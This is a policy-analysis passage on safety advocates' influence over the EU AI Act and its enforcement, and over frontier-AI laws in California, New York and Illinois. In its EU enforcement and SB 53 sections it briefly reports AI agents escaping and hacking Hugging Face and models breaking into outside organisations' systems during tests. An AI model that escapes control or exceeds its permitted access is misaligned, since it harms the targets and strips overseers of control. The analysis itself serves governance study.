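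The EU would probably have passed some rules on general-purpose AI without FLI, though ChatGPT probably made them stronger. FLI most plausibly contributed by keeping the issue under discussion in 2021 and 2022, when few groups outside the industry were lobbying on it. FLI may also have had a more specific influence on the ban on manipulation, which has less to do with extinction. It said that a ban limited to subliminal methods would leave loopholes, and Tudorache then pushed for a broader one.

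Corporate Europe Observatory thinks that talk of existential risk helped technology companies by giving them access to politicians and drawing attention away from present harms. That may be true of company executives who warned about the distant future while their lobbyists opposed binding rules. It doesn't describe FLI's work on the Act well, because FLI was asking for the independent checks that the companies were trying to remove.

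Industry also had far more access to policymakers than civil society did. MEPs registered 277 meetings about AI in roughly the first nine months of 2023. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings that year, 84 of them with industry. But these counts are weak evidence of influence. Companies asked for no rules at all on some models, for example, and didn't get that.

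### Paris, Berlin and Rome

National governments nearly removed the rules in the last weeks. France had high hopes for Mistral, a start-up founded in May 2023, and Germany for Aleph Alpha, which had raised about 500 million dollars. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser, claimed that Parliament's text would effectively ban European language models. He also helped organise an open letter against it from 150 European companies.

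In October, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss AI. Afterwards the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation", including for general-purpose AI, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. The three governments then opposed binding rules on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

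The Council's voting rules explain why three governments could do this. The AI Act needed the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a law. In 2023 the populations of Germany, France and Italy came to roughly

(84 + 68 + 59) / 448 ≈ 47%

of the total. They needed only one more government, of any size. A small country's vote may therefore matter a great deal when large ones are divided, even if nobody outside the EU would copy its national laws.

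A Brussels office can follow such a dispute but has few ways to settle it. The French position depended on ministers and company founders in Paris, and the German one on a coalition government in Berlin. FLI's small team was well placed to advise MEPs, but MEPs do not control how the French government votes. The groups needed people who already knew the economy ministries, and needed them before the trilogues, because by November 2023 the three governments had committed themselves.

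Such people might not have succeeded. Tallberg and colleagues found that all kinds of organisations supported some regulation of AI, but businesses preferred laxer rules than other groups. The gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. Safety groups therefore face the most organised opposition in the capitals that matter most, where ministers also consider jobs and national pride.

The compromise kept the binding rules but left much to be decided later, including the contents of the code of practice that developers could follow to show compliance.

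### The Code of Practice

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts in September 2024 to draft the Code, and nearly 1,000 participants commented on the drafts. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns publicly about human extinction, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in this field. These appointments probably gave people concerned about catastrophic risk more influence than any written submission, because they could write the text themselves.

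But the companies that would have to follow the Code had privileges that other participants lacked. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based on interviews and lobbying papers, concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages from early on. They attended dedicated workshops with the Commission, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reports that model developers also had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft near the end. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

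Some special access for developers was reasonable, because only they know how they test their models. Letting only them see a late draft is harder to defend. Small organisations also struggled because the drafting moved fast and required technical knowledge that many participants did not have, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

The drafts also brought safety groups' priorities into conflict with those of human-rights groups. The second draft listed nuclear risks and loss of human oversight among the main systemic risks, but threats to fundamental rights only among additional ones. Critics objected that the law makes no such distinction. In March 2025, MEPs complained that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

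The final version, of July 2025, drops the two lists. It still names four risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must address: loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also work out whether other dangers, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic. Few laws or official codes had named loss of control over AI as a risk companies must assess, so its inclusion was a considerable success for people worried about existential risk.

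Torchio and Goodger found that the last draft removed protection for whistleblowers and a requirement for developers to assess whether their safety measures were adequate. It kept outside evaluation of new systemic-risk models, except those similarly safe to a model that already complies. FLI had failed to get independent assessment into the Act, so it got part of what it wanted through the Code, although the Code is voluntary and the exception is large. Industry's access evidently weakened the Code, but the companies did not decide everything in it.

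Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and can show compliance in other ways.

### The 2026 amendments

In late 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify and delay parts of the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blamed the wider package of digital reforms, the Digital Omnibus, largely on American technology companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. European manufacturers' interests seem to have mattered at least as much in the final dispute over AI.

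Talks broke down in late April 2026 because centre-right MEPs, with German support, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow the rules for their own industries instead of the AI Act. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI, but his Social Democrat coalition partners disagreed. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that the day before the talks, the Social Democrats' group in the German parliament sent the party's MEPs a letter headed "VERY URGENT", urging them to resist. A safety group with contacts among the Social Democrats in Berlin could have used them to reach MEPs.

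On 7 May, negotiators agreed to delay the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They also agreed to ban, from December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The agreement did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, which existential-risk groups care about most, since the delayed rules mostly concern uses such as recruitment and medical equipment. One likely reason the timetable stayed the same is that the rules for models already applied and most large developers had signed the Code, so a delay would have brought those developers little relief. The safety groups had lobbied for strong enforcement, but there is no good evidence that they saved the timetable. Still, the rules for models have now survived one serious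 attempt to loosen the Act, whereas the Scottish promise of a future-generations commissioner did not last one parliamentary term.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, have a model withdrawn from the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

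Some requests went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. More than 30 other companies received questions about copyright and training data. Both sets of questions matter for the law, but only those about security and testing bear directly on catastrophic risk.

The summer's incidents had given the Office an early test. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies told the Commission before the public knew. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that on 6 November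 the Office asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

By 24 November the Commission was still collecting information and had not announced a formal investigation of a model developer or a fine. Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and investigations could follow. An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss think tank Pour Demain urged EU leaders to go further if the answers were inadequate, up to fines and removal from the market. The letter also asked for staff who can check developers' claims about their computing power and test results (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

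The AI Office is short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 a year earlier, though that figure covers the whole institute. The EU also faces political pressure. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

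Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, and exempts models used only for research and development before that. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California may be running on a model that is not sold in Europe. But a company that plans to sell a model in Europe has duties while still developing it, and a break-in that harms European systems is the kind of danger the Act is meant to prevent.

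The same gap exists in the Code. Torchio and Goodger point out that developers need not send their full reports to the AI Office until they release a model, so the Office may learn of a dangerous capability too late.

Existential-risk researchers now have formal positions in this system. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote CSER's 2021 comments, chairs the panel of 60 independent scientists that supports enforcement. His deputy is Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, but it can't fine anyone. This gives the researchers better access than the secretariat of a British all-party group ever had, and to a regulator with real powers.

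### Do EU rules spread to other countries?

Much of the case for working in Brussels depends on the Brussels effect. The effect is de facto when companies follow the EU's rules elsewhere because it is cheaper or easier than making two versions of a product, and de jure when other governments write similar laws. In the terms of diffusion research, the effect combines competition, learning and imitation.

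Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that parts of the AI Act were likely to have both a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside the EU, and a de jure one, in which other governments copy them. They listed five conditions for the de facto effect: a large market, stricter rules than elsewhere, a competent regulator, customers who keep buying despite higher costs, and separate versions that are expensive to make. They expected the strongest effect for high-risk products such as medical devices, and thought foundation models might also be affected, even though the draft had no rules for them. They considered China more likely than the United States to copy EU law.

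*Supplement to The Brussels Effect and AI* explains that its two authors wanted to know whether people worried about advanced AI should work on EU policy. This work would be worthwhile if EU rules affected how companies build such systems, outsiders could improve those rules, the rules spread beyond the EU, and no better opportunity existed elsewhere. The authors were about 75% confident that a stronger Brussels effect would be desirable, and more confident that improving the rules would be, because bad rules can spread as easily as good ones.

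Alex Engler was more doubtful in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He agreed that the Act would affect AI systems around the world, but expected only a limited Brussels effect in the strict sense. On this view, an American company that changes its recruitment software for European employers can keep selling the old version at home.

It is too early to test the main prediction, because the high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* also notes that much of the Act's implementation is unfinished. The rules on general-purpose models offer better evidence so far. A developer trains one very expensive model and sells it everywhere, so tests done for Brussels also cover the model that Americans use. The largest American developers signed the Code, and they probably don't keep separate safety teams for Europe.

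However, many of these companies had safety policies before the Code existed, so their behaviour may have changed little. Other duties, such as sending documents to the AI Office, are easy to limit to Europe. A company can also release a model later in the EU, or not at all.

Evidence that other governments are copying the EU's rules is mixed. South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024 with duties for "high-impact" systems, which resemble the EU's high-risk category. California and New York have since passed laws on the largest models, but their computation threshold is ten times the EU's and matches one in a 2023 US executive order. The US federal government has opposed the EU's rules, and Leicht's warning about a backlash against European-style regulation looks reasonable there. The EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, but has so far failed to persuade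 Trump.

### A large market with few leading developers

The EU has about 450 million consumers, and its AI Act applies to any company selling AI to them. It has few companies near the AI frontier, of which Mistral is the best known. Its power over OpenAI or Google therefore comes from their wish to do business in Europe, whereas California or Washington can also regulate them because they are based there.

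This power is limited by how much a company earns in the EU. Suppose a company has worldwide sales of €40 billion and earns €3 billion a year in profit from the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide sales, or €1.2 billion, so the company would rather spend €500 million on safety tests than be fined or leave the EU market. But if the rules meant delaying a model by six months, and the company expected the delay to cost it €10 billion, it might leave instead. EU law is therefore well suited to requiring tests and reports, but not to stopping a race between American companies.

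*EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* argues that the EU's influence also depends on how AI develops. If companies make their money by selling models to the public, they need European customers, and the AI Office can see what they sell. If they keep their best systems internal and use them to build better ones, the most dangerous period may come before any sale. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the Commission received a briefing, but its legal authority depended partly on whether Anthropic planned to sell the model in the EU.

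Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain compared the EU's handling of Mythos with Britain's. The British institute published tests of Mythos within six days, but relied on the company's goodwill to run them. The EU had the legal powers but much less technical skill. Farrell recommended combining legal powers with technical skill, which would also suit a safety group with staff in both places.

An American with good contacts in Congress has little reason to move to Brussels. Germans and Italians have more reason to work on the AI Act, because their governments vote on every change to it and it already binds the largest developers. The next opportunity to influence the rules is the review of the Code, due by 2027. Torchio and Goodger want the revised Code to require companies to report to the AI Office before deploying a model, and to restore protection for whistleblowers. The summer's escapes took place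 before deployment, the period these reports would cover.

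## Frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California has more direct power over them than the EU does. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each passed a law on frontier models, and the three texts are largely the same. Safety groups sponsored California's law, which came first. But all three laws require much less of developers than the first bill those groups backed, which California's governor vetoed.

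### Why safety groups turned to the states

When safety groups first backed a state bill, Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risks from AI and showed little sign of passing one. A state legislature can act within a year. For example, state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August.

Politicians were harder to reach in California than in small countries. The state has about 39 million people and 40 state senators, so each senator represents almost a million people, more than a US House member does. The groups gained access through one interested legislator, whose district included leading AI companies, and through the state's custom of letting outside organisations sponsor bills.

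In Congress and in New York, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. California calls that legislator the author and uses "sponsor" for an outside organisation that promotes the bill, typically by suggesting the idea, helping with the draft, finding witnesses and negotiating with opponents. The legislature's analyses name the sponsors, sometimes under the heading "source". This makes a group's claims easier to check in California than in London or Brussels, although an analysis doesn't record who wrote which clause.

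The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as co-sponsors of SB 1047. The first is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Encode Justice, now called Encode, began as a youth organisation concerned with AI's effects on society. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic inequality and wanted the public to have access to computing power for AI research. So only one of the three existed mainly because of catastrophic risk, and a senator could support the bill for reasons other than preventing extinction.

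### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The March 2024 version required developers to adopt a list of safeguards before training such a model, including the ability to shut it down completely. A developer was exempt from this requirement if it certified, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon.

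The legislature had softened the bill by the time it passed. The certificate was gone, and the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It was still far stricter than anything in force in the United States. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to:

- write safety protocols and be able to shut the system down before training began;
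- test whether the model could cause or enable critical harm before releasing it, and not release it if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an outside auditor to check their compliance.

The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to find out whether customers meant to train such a model. It set up a Board of Frontier Models to update the rules and began work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. If a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could fine its developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

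Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic had asked for changes, and after the August amendments it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Trade associations argued that a law aimed at the most expensive models would miss dangerous ones that small companies could build, while burdening responsible companies.

Governor Gavin Newsom adopted much of that argument when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a system, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

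But Newsom rejected two other arguments against the bill. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's co-sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. The veto also gave them a chance to pass a milder bill, because Newsom had promised to act and would find it awkward to refuse one.

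### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead a working group on frontier models. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more, report incidents and let outsiders check their claims.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began as a measure to protect whistleblowers and set up CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May 2025, before the bill contained most of its important provisions. In July, Wiener added the working group's main ideas, a change Encode AI (2025) welcomed in a press release. The Assembly passed the full version 45–7 on 12 September (California Legislature, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

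The legislature's analyses list the same three sponsors for SB 53: Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a newer organisation that promotes AI safety laws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, whistleblower protections and plan for CalCompute. It dropped the Board, the shutdown requirement, the checks on cloud customers and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. SB 1047 had tried to set a safety standard, whereas SB 53 has each large developer write its own. Under the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model and, every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency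 Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

Late amendments on 5 September weakened the bill further. They removed the requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the annual revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer and excluded contractors, such as outside testers, from the whistleblower protections. The Assembly committee noted that some advocates may not have had time to revise their positions, so the long list of supporters in its analysis may partly reflect the earlier, stronger text.

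Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 applies even more strongly to the law he signed. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a test of company size, which the working group had cautioned against in its report. Its maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company 3%. Newsom probably changed his mind because the duties had become light enough for him and part of the industry to accept. SB 53 does address another of his complaints by making companies produce the kind of evidence he had asked for.

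SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a group can no longer get such rules passed by San Francisco's city council. The Illinois law contains a similar ban. Opponents of state AI laws want Congress to restrict the states in the same way.

### New York copies a weaker law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version both houses passed in June 2025, had the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Its maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million were 10% and 30% of $100 million, the same amounts SB 1047's formula gave for the cheapest model it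 covered. SB 1047 was vetoed, but its ideas reached New York before California had a frontier AI safety law to copy. Some of them came through Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode who worked on both bills.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. They introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and she signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the June text with one taken largely from SB 53. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan called this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento effect", named after California's capital by analogy with the Brussels effect.

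New York lost several protections in the exchange:

- the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- the duty to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- coverage of cheaper models that a company trains on the output of a frontier model;
- the Attorney General's right to see a developer's safety protocol almost in full;
- the higher fines, which fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

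The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. Under the June text, a company would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. California's definition, which New York adopted, mostly requires a death or injury.

New York's law kept or gained some advantages over California's. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the amended text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires frameworks to describe safety practices "in detail". The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that developers pay for and that can make rules, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* emphasises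 these differences and blames technology lobbyists and investors for spending millions to weaken the bill.

Copying SB 53 clearly made New York's law weaker than the text its legislature had passed in June. It is harder to tell whether New York would have had a stronger law without SB 53, because Hochul might have vetoed the June text, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Once SB 53 existed, Hochul could sign a version based on it, and the bill's opponents could ask for the same milder rules California already had.

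California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, five days before New York legislators introduced their copy of it, so New York could not have learned from the law's results. Governor Hochul said she wanted a common benchmark for the leading technology states, which looks more like imitation and a wish not to be stricter than a rival. A smaller jurisdiction followed a larger one, as in Shipan and Volden's study of smoking laws.

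### Illinois adds audits

One bill before the Illinois General Assembly repeated SB 53's findings almost word for word, while another, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, used the older definition of critical harm. The bill that passed, SB 315, follows California's definitions. The Daily Herald reported that the House approved it 110 to 0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

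The main addition is an annual audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with proven competence in frontier model safety, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. SB 1047 had included such audits, but legislators removed them from both the RAISE Act and SB 53 before passing those bills.

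In Illinois, an auditor checks whether a company has done what it promised in its framework. The auditor isn't required to judge whether those promises were good enough, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. The audits are still important because outsiders in California and New York have little way of knowing whether a company follows its own rules.

The next table follows four of the strictest provisions through the five texts.

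| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE (June 2025) | SB 53 (Sept 2025) | RAISE (March 2026) | SB 315 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Highest fine | 30% of the cost of training computation | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

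The three laws now on the books compare as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; send the state summaries of internal risks | Same, plus file a disclosure statement and help pay for the regulator | Same as New York, plus an annual independent audit |
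| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

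The California and New York laws, and Illinois's SB 315 as the General Assembly printed it before final passage, define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Some published accounts instead repeat the figure of 100 people from New York's June 2025 text, and the Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* gives 100 million.

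That bar is very low by the standards of existential-risk research. The lowest threshold Sundaram and Mani list for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths, 200,000 times as many. A low bar suits a disclosure law, since a company that looks for ways its model could kill 50 people will probably notice some of the ways it could kill far more. But none of the three laws requires a company to treat a risk to all of humanity differently from the risk of an industrial accident.

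### Is there now a national standard?

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national compliance standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging "patchwork". The first description fits the laws' definitions better, because a company that knows whether California's law covers it also knows whether the other two do. But each state still has its own rules on deadlines, fees and audits.

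California, New York and Illinois have roughly

(39 + 20 + 13) / 340 ≈ 21%

of the US population and produce about a quarter of the country's economic output. No large developer would give up a market of that size to avoid writing a few reports. Market share alone doesn't create a national standard, however. As with the EU's Code, the laws reach further mainly because developers sell the same model everywhere. Location matters as well, since Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California.

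If companies find it easiest to have one set of procedures, the strictest state's law determines what those are. From 2027, a developer will probably build its reporting system around the 72-hour deadline, even though California allows 15 days. One more state with a strict rule could therefore change practice nationwide, if the rule is cheap enough for companies to accept and Congress doesn't override it.

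Company support suggests that the standard may last, but also that it is mild. Anthropic told the California legislature that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed. Wiener's office likewise presented the bill as a way to turn voluntary commitments into law. OpenAI argued in 2025 for national rules instead of a state-by-state approach, but it supported the Illinois bill a year later. By then two states had nearly identical laws, and a third added little work for companies apart from the audits.

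A law that requires companies to do what they already do can still make a difference later. Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure. SB 53 makes cutting back harder but doesn't rule it out. A company must follow its own framework, but it can weaken that framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

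### The first year of SB 53

Large developers have had to publish frameworks since January 2026, and the first public dispute followed within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The accusation would have had no legal force a year earlier. The dispute also showed that a company's legal duties can depend on how it interprets its own framework.

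The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a larger gap. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Many people would say that OpenAI lost control of the agents that escaped and hacked Hugging Face. But if nobody was hurt and the damage fell short of a catastrophe, the company would have to report such a break-in only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One of the September 2025 amendments had limited several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. New York's June 2025 text would probably have covered the escape.

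*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a 13-author report published by the Carnegie Endowment, assesses SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes the law as a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policies, but concludes that California must do more to ensure that the government learns of serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that automates AI research. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

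It will take longer to judge whether companies are behaving differently. The state's first public summary of incidents is due in January 2027 and will not name companies, and the summaries of internal risks are confidential. So officials at the Office of Emergency Services will know much more about compliance than the groups that sponsored the law.

### Industry's objections

In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They repeated their argument that a law about dangerous models should not depend on developer size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The working group had made the same point. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need to act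 again. As a partial remedy, SB 53 requires smaller companies that train frontier models to report incidents and publish basic information about each model, although it sets fines only for large companies. The objection is a good reason to widen the law but a poor reason to exempt the companies with the most capable systems.

The associations also worried that a developer might be held responsible for dangers created by other businesses that modify its model after release. SB 53's computing threshold includes the developer's own later changes, but the law has no clause about changes made by unconnected companies. This gap will probably cause few problems under SB 53, since the duties mostly concern the developer's own tests and statements, but it would matter a great deal under a law that made developers liable for harm.

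The associations' third complaint was that quarterly summaries of internal risks could attract hackers or foreign spies. They wanted companies to be free to leave out anything confidential without explaining why. The legislature let companies redact trade secrets and security information but required them to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely could. It also exempted the summaries from public records requests and told the Office of Emergency Services to restrict who can read them. These protections are reasonable as written, but whether they are enough depends on security at the office, which had no previous experience of holding AI companies' secrets.

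The associations also called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, but they did not get the grace period. However, the fine depends on how serious the violation is, only the Attorney General can seek it, and a false statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable at the time. For companies with revenue above $500 million, a penalty too small to deter them seems the greater danger.

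### Utah's failed bill

Utah shows how much a state's politics matter. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator and former Google employee, proposed H.B. 286, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing serious risks to public safety and to children, and would have protected whistleblowers. Its disclosure duties were broadly similar to California's. A House committee approved the bill, but the White House then told the state Senate's Republican leaders that it was categorically opposed. The legislature adjourned in March without passing the bill.

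Some Republicans support such laws. At least 30 of the 110 House votes for Illinois's SB 315 must have come from Republicans, because Democrats hold only 78 seats in that chamber. The states differed in who could stop a bill. Utah's legislative leaders belong to the president's party and had reason to avoid a quarrel with him, whereas the Democrats who run California, New York and Illinois had little to lose from one. Well before Illinois passed SB 315, the White House had made clear that it opposed state AI laws, but this did not stop the bill.

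Companies also had less reason to negotiate over the text in Utah than in California, because Utah has about 1% of the US population and none of the leading AI developers. The reference to children may have helped the bill locally by linking it to a familiar worry, but the bill still failed. We can't tell from one failure which of these differences was decisive, but it suggests that a sympathetic author and a mild text are not enough when the leaders of the chamber answer to someone who opposes the bill.

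### How much the sponsors can claim

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) presented the signing as the end of a multi-year campaign led by Wiener and the three sponsors. The official analyses confirm that the sponsors took part, which is better evidence than most lobbying groups can offer, but they don't show what would have happened without them. Wiener had announced an outline of an AI safety bill in 2023, before SB 1047, and might have continued with other allies.

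The best argument for the sponsors' influence is the sequence of events. Newsom set up his working group because he had vetoed their bill, SB 1047. SB 53 drew on the group's report, New York copied SB 53, and Illinois built on both laws. If SB 1047 would not have existed without the sponsors, they contributed to all three laws even though their bill failed. An evaluator who counted only enacted laws would have given their 2024 work no credit.

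Other people could have started a similar sequence. By 2025 the large developers already published safety policies, the EU had a law, and governments in several countries were looking for rules that companies would accept. Without SB 1047, California might well have passed a disclosure law anyway, a year or two later. The sponsors more plausibly influenced the law's contents, especially its focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. A law written mainly by consumer groups would probably have given these risks less priority than discrimination or privacy.

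SB 53's list of supporters has more than 50 names, though three are versions of Encode's. It includes existential-risk groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, along with trade unions, parents' organisations and the University of California. Unions have members in every district and legislators know them well, so their support may have influenced the Assembly more than another letter from a research institute. Existential-risk groups contributed technical knowledge and had a reason to keep working on the subject after the veto.

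The sponsors' record resembles the Future of Life Institute's in Brussels. They were most successful in shaping which companies and dangers the law would cover. They were least successful with the rules that would have cost companies the most, and failed to get the shutdown requirement, the release ban or California's audits. Illinois later restored one of these three, but the evidence that safety groups were responsible is weaker there than in California, where official documents name the sponsors.

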